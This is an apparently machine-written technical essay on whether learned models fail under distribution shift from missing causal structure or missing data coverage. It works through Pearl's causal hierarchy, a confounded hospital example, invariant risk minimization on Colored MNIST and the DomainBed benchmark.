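# Do learned models fail in new situations for lack of causal understanding or for lack of data coverage?

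## The two explanations and how a test could separate them

Machine learning uses examples to set the adjustable numbers in a program so that the program gives useful answers on new cases. Today the program is usually a neural network, which turns an input (such as a photograph, a patient's record or a passage of text) into an answer through many layers of arithmetic. These networks tend to be accurate on new cases from the same source as their training examples. They are often much less accurate on cases from other sources, such as another hospital, roads in another country, or sketches instead of photographs.

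Researchers disagree about why networks fail in new situations. One explanation is that they learn correlations and have no model of what causes what. The other is that their training data left out those situations, and that broader data would fix the failures without adding a causal model. The two explanations imply different remedies, a new method or new data, and different grounds for trusting a system in an unfamiliar situation.

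### Ordinary training and distribution shift

The standard recipe is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. A loss function scores how wrong each answer is, and training searches for the network g with the lowest average loss over the n examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, g(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct answer. If the examples come from several sources, ERM pools them. When the training examples and the later cases are independent draws from the same probability distribution, enough examples are mathematically guaranteed to bring a suitable learner's error as close as one likes to the lowest achievable. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) counts that condition among the things that made the field's successes possible. The guarantee no longer holds once the distribution changes. Any such change is called a distribution shift, and each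 source of data with its own distribution is called an environment.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) describes the common kinds of shift as differences between two environments. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), differs, but P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. An example is a clinic whose patients are older than the training hospital's, provided that age is recorded and relates to the answer in the same way in both places. In label shift, the answers change in frequency, as when an epidemic makes a disease common without changing how it appears in patients. Concept shift is worse for a trained network because P(Y | X) itself changes, so the same record now has a different correct answer.

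Some inputs fit none of these because they are unlike anything in the training data. The usual definition of concept shift compares P(Y | X) in two environments at the same X, so it requires both to contain that X. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives definitions that don't need this overlap. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a network still produces a confident output for an entity it has never learned about, with nothing to mark it as a guess. Sometimes nobody could have supplied the examples, as with the parachute for landing a rover on Mars mentioned in *Learning Causal Models Online* (Javed, White and Bengio, 2020).

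### Seeing, doing and imagining

A causal model describes which variables influence which, well enough to predict what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. It is usually drawn as a causal graph, with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. Each variable has an assignment, which sets its value to a function of its direct causes plus some noise. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the assignment for X with the fixed value x and leaves every other assignment unchanged.

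Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built much of the mathematics of causal inference, sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Questions of association ask what seeing X tells us about Y, written P(y | x). Questions of intervention ask what Y will do if we set X, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions ask what Y would have been had X been different, given what actually happened. Pearl argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

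A made-up hospital shows the gap between seeing and doing. Half of its patients have a severe form of a disease and half a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Mild patients recover with probability 0.9 on the drug and 0.8 off it; for severe patients the figures are 0.4 and 0.3. The drug therefore adds ten percentage points for everybody. In a thousand patients the counts come out like this:

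| | Mild | Severe | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90 of 100 recover | 160 of 400 recover | 250 of 500 (0.50) |
| Untreated | 320 of 400 recover | 30 of 100 recover | 350 of 500 (0.70) |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column will conclude that the drug does harm. The causal graph shows what went wrong. It has an arrow from treatment to recovery, but also arrows from severity to both, which makes severity a confounder: a common cause of the two things under comparison. To find the effect of treating, Pearl's adjustment formula takes the recovery rate at each level of severity z and averages over how common that level is among all patients:

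P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ_z P(recovery | treatment, z) P(z)

This gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65 with the drug and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 without it. The observed recovery rate among treated patients is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50, which weights the same two rates differently because four in five treated patients have severe cases.

Now train a network by ERM on records that list treatment and outcome and leave out severity. It will settle on 0.50 and 0.70, and ten million more records will only add decimal places. Those numbers are right as forecasts for patients of this hospital under its present habits. As advice on whom to treat they are wrong, and acting on them would be costly: 60% of patients recover now, 55% would if the doctors stopped using the drug, and 65% would if everybody got it. Nothing in the two-column records betrays the error, since a world with a harmful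 drug and no role for severity would produce exactly the same records. (A general theorem says that observation nearly always leaves the effects of interventions open in this way.)

Recording severity corrects the estimate only if the analyst knows to average over it. Pearl points out that a graph in which all three variables are linked has no testable implications, so the corrected estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the graph is right. If the analyst had instead recorded the patient's fever a week after treatment, which the drug affects, the same averaging would have distorted the result. Randomizing treatment also corrects the estimate. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, severity no longer affects treatment, half the patients in each group are severe cases, and the plain comparison gives 0.65 against 0.55. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*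 (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) notes that such trials are expensive and sometimes unethical or impossible.

Even a perfect trial leaves counterfactual questions open, such as whether a severe patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Gendron and colleagues describe three steps for calculating the answer, which are to infer the patient's likely unobserved circumstances from what happened, change the treatment in the model, and recompute the outcome. The second step is easy, but the first and third need the actual assignments. Trial recovery rates of 40 in 100 with the drug and 30 in 100 without it are compatible with different answers. If the drug never hurts anyone, the 30 who would recover untreated are among the 40 who recover on the drug, so the probability that she would have recovered without it is 0.75. If the drug instead cures 40 who would have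 stayed ill and prevents the recovery of 30 others, she would certainly not have recovered without it.

The example also complicates the list of shifts, because the kind of shift depends partly on what the data recorded. Suppose a second hospital with the same patients assigns the drug by lottery. For a network trained without data on severity, this is an especially bad concept shift, because the recovery rates change from 0.50 versus 0.70 to 0.65 versus 0.55, which reverses their ranking. For a network with severity among its inputs, it is only a covariate shift. Familiar combinations of inputs appear in new proportions, but the recovery rate for each combination stays the same. Reddy and colleagues make the more general point that when an unrecorded variable influences both inputs and answers, a change in its distribution can produce all the kinds of shift at once.

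### Three kinds of coverage

"More data" could mean three things here, and much of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

More samples of the same kind, meaning further records from the first hospital with the same columns, make the wrong answer more precise. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with images. If birds in the training photographs always appear against blue sky, shape and background predict the label "bird" equally well, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Even with infinitely many such photographs, a network that uses only the sky could score perfectly on further photographs of the same sort.

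More varied data can mean records from other places or records that show more of each situation. How much they help depends on how they vary. A second hospital with the same treatment habits adds nothing. But if the second hospital does the reverse, treating 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones, its own records are misleading in the other direction (0.80 treated against 0.40 untreated). Ordinary training on the pooled records of both hospitals, equal in size, then gives 0.65 against 0.55. This is exactly the correct causal answer, reached without a causal method, because the two hospitals' habits happened to cancel.

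Interventional data are records in which someone set the treatment from outside, as in the lottery. They give the right answer by design. But if ERM trains on the lottery records mixed with an equal number from the first hospital, and nothing marks which is which, it learns 0.575 for treated patients and 0.625 for untreated ones, so the drug still looks harmful. The learner also needs a way to tell the two sources apart.

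### Each explanation at its strongest

In Pearl's version of the causal explanation, passive observation alone cannot answer questions about interventions, "regardless of how big the data", and a cleverer training objective does not help if it refers only to the observed data. On this view, robustness "requires a causal model of the environment", because when the environment changes, one cannot tell from correlations which mechanism changed.

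Schölkopf and colleagues explain why a causal model should adapt easily to new situations, using the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, and so different joint distributions of altitude and temperature, but the physics that makes high places colder is the same in both. A model that combines the distribution of altitude with the distribution of temperature given altitude therefore needs only the first part replaced when it moves from one country to the other, whereas a model that combines the distribution of temperature with the distribution of altitude given temperature needs both parts replaced. Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize more generally that small changes in the world usually affect few causal mechanisms, so a model that represents the mechanisms as separate modules can keep most of them.

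*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes the boldest recent case for the causal explanation. It presents a theorem that any method with guaranteed performance across environments must encode causal structure. The result depends largely on how the paper defines its terms. A feature counts as spurious if its relation to the answer varies in some environment, and as causal otherwise, and a method must perform well in the worst environment. A network could use features that are spurious in this sense and still do well in every environment that occurs in practice. The theorem therefore supports the causal explanation most where worst-case performance matters.

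The case for the coverage explanation rests on experiments and some theory. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied why a family of models trained on captioned web images handled unusual pictures so well. They tested five possible causes, including the captions and the training objective, and traced the robustness almost entirely to the greater diversity of the training images. They also ruled out the number of images, because earlier work had shown that changing the number drawn from the same distribution affects accuracy but not robustness. The serious form of the coverage explanation is therefore that models fail in new situations because their training data lacks variety.

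A proof by Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, shows how variety alone might do the job. Their task is tiny. Each training sequence contains some filler, a trigger symbol, an answer symbol, an equally long stretch of filler, and the trigger again; the network must then repeat the answer. Two rules work. One is to find the earlier trigger and copy what follows it. The other is to copy whatever stands in the middle of the sequence, which goes wrong once the two stretches of filler differ in length. Write q_ℓ for the share of sequences whose stretches have length ℓ. What decides between the rules is the ratio

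R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

R equals 1 when every sequence has the same length and drops to about 0.14 when lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common. When R is above a threshold that shrinks as the number of different triggers grows, training produces a network that fails on some unequal sequences, even with unlimited samples. When R is below a similar threshold, training produces the copying rule, which works on all of them.

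The varied training set contains no unequal sequences either, so the middle-position rule would still score 100% on it. Variety weakened the network's tendency to learn this shortcut, without including any examples of the test situation. This fits with the point about birds and sky, since the data still do not determine the rule and the learner's biases decide which one it learns, but it also means that data can change those biases. The proof covers a one-layer network that takes a single large training step on each of two weight matrices. It is uncertain how widely the result applies, though a similar switch appeared in experiments with more ordinary training.

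### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter has roughly four levers, and the explanations differ on three of them.

| What the experimenter changes | If causal structure is missing | If coverage is missing |
|---|---|---|
| More samples of the same kind | No repair | No repair, except for rare situations that now turn up often enough to learn |
| More varied situations, ordinary training | Repair where the variety breaks the misleading link; failure again under a new sort of change | Repair that grows with variety and spreads to neighbouring situations |
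| A causal method, same data | Repair without new data | Little gain over well-tuned ordinary training |
| The network's internals | Blocking the misleading feature, or supplying the missing one, restores accuracy | No compact repair; the network is a patchwork of local rules that only new data extend |

The top row cannot settle the question, though researchers have drawn conclusions from it. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested whether seven language models could tell if a sentence from a medical abstract stated a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Half of the sentences came from a text collection on which six of the models had trained, and half were too recent for any of the seven to have read. Accuracy on the two halves differed by less than 1.5 percentage points, and most models scored near the 25%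 expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that the models lack causal representations and that lack of exposure is not the problem. The result is too weak to support this. Reading a sentence once is not the same as practice in classifying such sentences, and familiarity with a sentence would not help a model that scores at chance because it cannot do the task at all. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and far behind current ones.

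Some results on variety support the coverage explanation. *EgoVerse* (2026), a robot-learning study with 16 demonstrators and 16 scenes, held the amount of data fixed and varied its make-up. Adding more scenes was the most reliable way to lower error in unfamiliar scenes. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of vision-based driving, going from one training condition to two raised accuracy on an unseen urban condition from 60.6% to 70.1%. Accuracy on the original condition fell slightly, from 100% to 98.3%, and adding a third condition lowered accuracy in another unseen setting from 99.4% to 94.1%. Variety therefore helps on average but sometimes hurts, which doesn't quite match either column of the table. These comparisons don't rule out a lack of causal understanding, because the added scenes and roads may have helped by breaking misleading correlations.

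A sharper test is to add a causal method while keeping the data fixed. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* under ideal conditions, with artificial data of 10 or 20 variables, no hidden confounders, and the same network design for every model. Some models could use all the other variables to predict a missing one, while the causal models could use only its direct causes. After interventions that none of the models had seen, the causal models did better when data were scarce, and their advantage was clearer when the graph had few arrows. They also adapted fastest to the change. This seems to support the causal explanation, but the advantage was limited to small datasets.

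A causal method can also fail when the model's errors do have a causal source. Reddy and colleagues built data in which Y rises with X inside every environment, while a hidden variable makes the environments with higher X have lower Y overall. Ordinary regression learned a falling line. So did three methods designed for new environments, including the standard causal one, which searches for relations that hold in every environment. The model recovered the right direction when it was told which environment it was in, through summary figures such as the mean and spread of X. So when ERM matches a causal method on a benchmark, it may be because the causal method's assumptions failed there.

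The newest and least tried kind of test alters a network's internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review of attempts to work out what the parts of a network do, proposes finding the components that respond in unfamiliar conditions and forcing the computation to run only through them. So far this is mostly a proposal. *Facts in Stats* (2025) took selected weights from a language model trained on highly varied text, froze them inside a fresh model, and trained the rest on text with little variety. Transplanting one module sped up learning, while transplanting several others made little difference. A compact part of the network could thus make up for some of the missing variety. The causal explanation predicts this result, but the module came from training on varied data and was not designed to be causal.

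### Where the two explanations merge

The two explanations may also overlap. Schölkopf and colleagues list ordinary training on a richer dataset as one way to approximate a causally robust predictor, provided the dataset is diverse enough to carry information about the other distributions that interventions could produce. They also interpret data augmentation, such as rotating or shifting training images, as a source of artificial interventions. If interventional data count as coverage, a defender of the coverage explanation can accept Pearl's limit and reply that the data should include interventions. Pearl's argument doesn't rule out this reply, because it concerns passive observation.

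The distinction is even less clear for language models, because much of the text they passively read reports experiments and the results of people's actions. In a 2023 interview with Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, Pearl granted that "You can learn a lot of causal information from books". A commenter on the LessWrong post *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* interpreted this as a change in Pearl's view of what the training data contain, with his framework unchanged. That interpretation seems right, but Pearl's concession still undercuts any quick argument that a model is confined to correlations because it was trained on a fixed body of text.

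Javed and colleagues warn that learning a causal structure may also, in the general case, require data that cover the complete distribution. If so, the causal remedy would replace one coverage problem with another that is just as hard.

Both explanations can also become circular. If a network succeeds in a new situation, one side can claim that the data must have covered it, and the other that the network must have learned a causal model. A fair test therefore needs terms defined in advance. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines coverage for simple sequence tasks. If two fragments of input have always led to the same output in otherwise identical contexts, a learner may swap one for the other. An unseen input counts as covered if a chain of such swaps links it to an input in the training data. Success on inputs that are not covered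 would require more than pattern matching. Nobody has defined coverage so precisely for photographs, roads or hospital records, so experimenters there can only state which of the three kinds of data they added and which they withheld.

The case still in dispute is the one where nobody can supply the relevant interventions. Javed and colleagues, for example, want an agent that decides against jumping off a cliff without ever having jumped off one. The agent will have no data on cliff jumps, so either its experience with stairs, dropped cups and low walls is varied enough for ordinary training to generalize to cliffs, or it needs a model of falling that it can apply to heights it has never encountered.

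## Coloured digits and invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, the best-known attempt to build a causal method into the training of neural networks, grew out of a statistical test. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) bases the test on the fact that, given all its direct causes, a target variable has the same distribution in every environment, as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself. The distribution generally varies between environments if it is conditioned on the target's effects, and it may vary if some of the direct causes are left out.

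Their method, invariant causal prediction, tries every subset of the recorded variables. For each subset, it fits a regression in each environment and tests whether the coefficients and the leftover errors match across environments. It reports as causes only the variables shared by every subset that passes. If the analyst sets the error rate at 5%, the chance of reporting any non-cause is at most 5%. The analyst does not have to know which variables the interventions affected. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they could no longer detect a difference, which makes the second gene a plausible cause.

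The method depends on differences between environments. If the environments are all alike, every subset of variables can pass the test, so the passing subsets have no variable in common and the method identifies no causes. It is also poorly suited to photographs, because the number of subsets doubles with every added variable and no single pixel determines whether an animal is a cow.

### From a test to a training objective

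Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea to neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their running example is a network trained to tell cows from camels. In photographs from one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in those from another, 90% do. Ordinary training (ERM) on the pooled photographs may produce the rule "green means cow". But the difference between 80% and 90% is evidence that the link between cows and grass depends on the place, and pooling discards this evidence.

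A numerical example from the same paper shows what the method looks for. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise,  X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. In both environments, the best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁. The best prediction from both inputs is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first environment and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second. Using both inputs reduces the error variance from 10 or 20 to below 1, so ERM will choose a predictor close to these. But the coefficients change with the environment, and if someone sets X₂ to a million, the prediction will be wrong by more than 900,000. Invariant causal prediction also fails, because even the right predictor's errors differ between the environments, as the noise in Y does.

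Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, drops the demand that the errors match. It splits the network into Φ, which turns an input into features, and w, a final step that turns the features into an answer. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the problem has two levels:

choose Φ and w to minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ),
such that in every training environment e, no other final step on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

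The lower level is the constraint that a single final step must be the best possible in each environment separately. Features that include the grass fail this test, because a network trained only in the second country would put more weight on grass than one trained only in the first. The upper level minimizes total loss among the features that pass. Without this minimization, features that ignore the input altogether could be chosen.

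This problem is hard to solve, since checking a single candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem for every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize over Φ:  Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The first term is the ordinary loss. The slope in the second term is the rate at which the loss in environment e would change if every prediction were scaled up slightly. It is zero when no rescaling of the predictions would help in that environment, and squaring it penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence. The number λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy, and at λ = 0 the method is ERM. A fixed multiplier can stand in for any linear final step but, importantly, not for a nonlinear one.

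### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but they flipped the label for a random 25% of the images. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

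A rule that uses only colour is therefore right on 85% of the pooled training images and 10% of the test images. A rule that uses only shape is right whenever the label is unflipped, which is 75% of the time in both training and test. Combining the two does not help ERM, because when shape and colour indicate different labels in the pooled data, colour is right 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule for that data always follows colour.

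The label noise is essential to this design. With clean labels, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy from shape alone, so ERM would gain no accuracy by favouring colour. Arjovsky and colleagues concede more generally that when some predictor makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training can also find an invariant predictor, though it would need data from many environments.

The penalty distinguishes the two rules by their slopes. With half the squared error as the loss and labels coded as +1 and −1, a colour rule that predicts c for one colour and −c for the other has slope c² − cm, where m is the share of images whose colour agrees with the label minus the share whose colour disagrees. Since m is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.8 in the second, the slope is zero at c = 0.6 in the first and at c = 0.8 in the second, and no nonzero c makes it zero in both. For the shape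 rule, m is 0.5 in both environments, so the slope is zero in both at c = 0.5. The penalty on colour is small, though. At the compromise c = 0.7, the colour rule's slopes are 0.07 and −0.07, whose squares are 0.0049, while its loss is 0.12 lower than the shape rule's, so the shape rule has the lower penalized loss only once λ reaches about 25.

These are the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues reported:

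| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of the greyscale network, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out a serious problem with how the networks were chosen. Arjovsky and colleagues had trained IRM with many random settings and kept the network that did best across environments that included the test environment, but they had picked ERM's settings arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment across random settings, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on test loss. But the IRMv1 network that did best on the training environments did worse in the test than a predictor that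 always outputs zero. So the training data held enough information to discard colour, but a user without test data would not have known which network had discarded it.

IRM also failed on another coloured version of MNIST in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), which used two colours per label and tried two ways of dividing the data into environments. IRM never beat ERM, while training on greyscale images worked perfectly. If each label had its own pair of colours, one possible reason is that colour identified the label in every environment and so counted as invariant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary it.

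### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments IRM needs in a simple model. Each example has a label, some invariant features whose relation to the label never changes, and d spurious features whose average link with the label differs between environments. The network receives a fixed linear mixture of all the features, and the number of examples is unlimited. With more than d training environments, barring unlikely coincidences, the solution to linear IRM is the best predictor that uses only the invariant features. With d or fewer, the solution relies on spurious features, yet it still meets IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

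A made-up case with d = 2 shows why. Suppose the spurious features are grass and sunshine, equally noisy everywhere. In one country, grass is linked to the label "cow" with strength 1 and sunshine with strength 2. In another, the strengths are 2 and 1. Each link varies, but the sum of the two features has a strength of 3 in both countries, so it looks invariant. In a third country, both strengths are 1 and the sum has a strength of 2, so the sum is not invariant. No other weighting of grass and sunshine keeps the same strength in all three countries. In general, each environment adds one equation that a falsely invariant combination must satisfy. With d weights, one can satisfy d equations but usually not d + 1.

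Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on artificial data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%, so IRM could succeed only with much lower training accuracy. With up to six environments, IRM mostly matched ERM. Both did well on similar new environments and failed badly when the researchers reversed the spurious links. With more than six environments, IRM came close to the best invariant predictor, and in some runs exactly six were enough. Training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

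Colored MNIST loosely fits the rule because it has one spurious dimension and two training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the spurious dimensions to far outnumber the environments in photographs.

Their result for nonlinear mixtures is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and reverts to the ERM solution everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero because hardly any training examples fall in the region where it uses the ERM solution, but in a sufficiently different environment it acts just like ERM. The only protection is to have training environments that roughly "cover" the possible ones, and they argue that ERM would do as well in that case. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training tends to find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs training environments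 that barely overlap, so that the network can in effect memorize them.

### The counterexample to IRMv1

More environments do not always help, because IRMv1 can fail for a different reason. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so that they could solve each objective exactly. In their counterexample the shape agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere. The colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The losses (half the squared error) were:

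| | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Colour agrees 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full two-level IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ without limit | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM behaves as intended, but IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does. Its solution predicts 0.96 when shape and colour agree and 0.29, in favour of the shape, when they conflict. In the first training environment the correct averages are 0.95 and 0.38, so the predictor is a little overconfident when shape and colour agree, which is the common case, and underconfident when they conflict. These errors cancel to zero when the slope in the penalty sums them over all images.

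This also explains why adding environments does not solve the problem. For a given predictor, the slope changes linearly with how often colour agrees with the label, so if it is zero at 80% and at 75%, it is zero at every other percentage. Kamath and colleagues found that adding any number of environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time does not change IRMv1's solution.

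The harm in this example affects only the predictors' confidence. All three follow the shape when they must answer yes or no, so all three are right 90% of the time in the test. With actual networks trained on coloured digits, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM rather than worse, although the failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

Limited data can also make IRMv1 fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which training with the exact IRMv1 constraint yields the shape rule, and shifted the percentages by half a point or less, as random sampling might. The same training then produced a model that output zero for every image, because no useful predictor met the constraint in all three environments. A moderate λ makes the method tolerant of such noise, but if λ is too small, the method behaves like ERM. The best value depends on the amount of data,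 and nobody had a principled way to choose it.

### Repairs

Some researchers have tried to lower the number of environments required. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022), by Wang, Si and colleagues, drops the penalty. In Rosenfeld's linear model, the average input for a given label changes between environments only because the spurious features change. The paper's first algorithm computes this average in each environment, finds the directions in which it stays constant, and runs ERM on those directions alone. It still needs d + 1 environments but avoids the unstable optimization. A second algorithm also compares how widely the inputs scatter, and needs only two environments if the scatter of the spurious features differs between them. A follow-up, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), uses the extra information in tasks with several labels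 to reduce the requirement to about d/k + 1 environments, where k is the number of labels. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) had already presented an algorithm for which the number of environments needed grows more slowly than d.

These reductions depend on strong assumptions about how the data are generated. For real images and text, Wang and colleagues had to apply their method to features from a trained network, where it did raise accuracy for the groups with the highest error rates.

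Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any useful set of variables predicts the target in the same way across environments. This holds even with two environments, linear relations and perfect knowledge of the statistics, so no fast method can work in every case unless P equals NP, which would overturn a famous conjecture in computer science. As a compromise, they propose penalizing each variable according to how unstable it makes the predictions, with an adjustable penalty that ranges from ERM to the causal solution. A user might prefer a middle setting because ignoring every unstable variable can reduce accuracy. For example, if 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another, ignoring the background is safest where the link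 might reverse, but it can make predictions less accurate wherever most cows still stand on grass.

Other repairs change how the networks train. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) retested seven versions of IRM on Colored MNIST. When each training step used all 50,000 images, as in earlier work, accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 67.9%. With small batches it ranged from 67.7% to 68.8%, so much of the apparent difference between versions came from batch size. All seven remained well short of the 75% ceiling. Zhang and colleagues also found that testing in a single environment can make a model look invariant when it isn't, so they averaged over several. One of the seven versions, from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), trains a separate predictor for each environment and combines them. Zhang and colleagues modified it to produce one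 shared predictor, which beat the other versions in nearly all settings across seven datasets.

Later papers have revised the penalty. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) reinterpreted it as a standard mathematical measure of fluctuation and proposed a more flexible measure. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) made the choice of λ part of training. One process lowers the overall loss while an opposing one strengthens the penalty. Their version outperformed its predecessor in most tests.

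The more recent papers deal with where the environments come from. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) notes that these methods need data already divided into well-defined environments, and seeks an alternative to IRM. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, build the environments by grouping problems that share the same logic, because collections of reasoning problems do not come sorted that way. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) keeps the differences between environments in the model, as an adjustable offset for each, whereas IRM searches for features free of those differences.

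### Two uses of the same variety

The condition on the number of environments is a coverage requirement. With too few environments, IRM fails as badly as ERM even with unlimited samples, so a defender of the coverage explanation can fairly say that the causal method also fails for lack of varied data.

But IRM uses the record of which image came from which environment, which ERM ignores. In a second version of Colored MNIST, colour could agree with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, instead of 80% in one and 90% in the other. Once pooled, the images would have the same distribution in both versions, so ERM would learn the same colour rule from either. IRM can discard colour in the original because colour's agreement with the label differs between environments, but it would have no basis for doing so in the second version.

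ERM can also learn to follow the shape, but it needs different data. If a third training environment of equal size were added, colour would have to agree with the label less than 55% of the time there. Colour's accuracy on the pooled images would then fall below 75%, and the most accurate rule would follow the shape. If colour agreed 10% of the time in the new environment, as in the test, its pooled accuracy would be 60%, and an ideal ERM network would score 75% in every environment, though colour would still affect its confidence. ERM therefore needs examples in which the misleading link between colour and label is broken or nearly so, whereas IRM only needs the link to vary between environments. A difference of ten percentage points in training can be enough for IRM to handle a complete reversal.

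This result supports the causal explanation, since a causal method fixed the failure without any examples of the new situation. However, the method needs the environment labels, and the link between shape and label must hold everywhere. Arjovsky (2019) writes in a doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that the problem is unsolvable without assumptions about the task. Kamath and colleagues show that if the links between features and labels can vary differently outside the range seen in training, even infinitely many training environments may fail to reveal which predictors are invariant elsewhere. They also show that two environments are almost always enough for full IRM if the links follow a single smooth formula throughout and the inputs and labels have finitely many possible values.

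IRM also learns only a small part of a causal model. The shape rule correctly implies that repainting a digit doesn't change its label, but it can't be used to predict how changing the label would affect the colour. For IRM to learn even this much from ordinary photographs, someone would have to sort them into environments that differ only in the misleading features, usually without knowing which features are misleading or how many there are.

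## Image benchmarks on which ordinary training matched causal methods

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has shown no advantage over ordinary training (ERM) on ordinary photographs. These contain whatever links the collectors happened to capture, whereas Colored MNIST was designed to contain a misleading link between color and label. The standard evidence comes from DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) presented in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

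### DomainBed

The first version of DomainBed has seven image datasets, each divided into environments. PACS shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. Office-Home and DomainNet also mix visual styles. The other two datasets use handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle in each environment, and Colored MNIST gives them misleading colours.

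Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods. Besides ERM and IRM, one gives more weight to environments with larger errors, one trains on blends of two images, one simulates the move to a new environment during training, and four train the network to produce similar features in every environment. Only IRM came from causal inference, so the comparison tests the causal explanation mainly through that one method.

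In each run, the researchers hid one environment and trained a network on the rest. For every method and hidden environment, they tried 20 random settings of the training procedure and used a fixed rule to pick one of the 20 resulting networks. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

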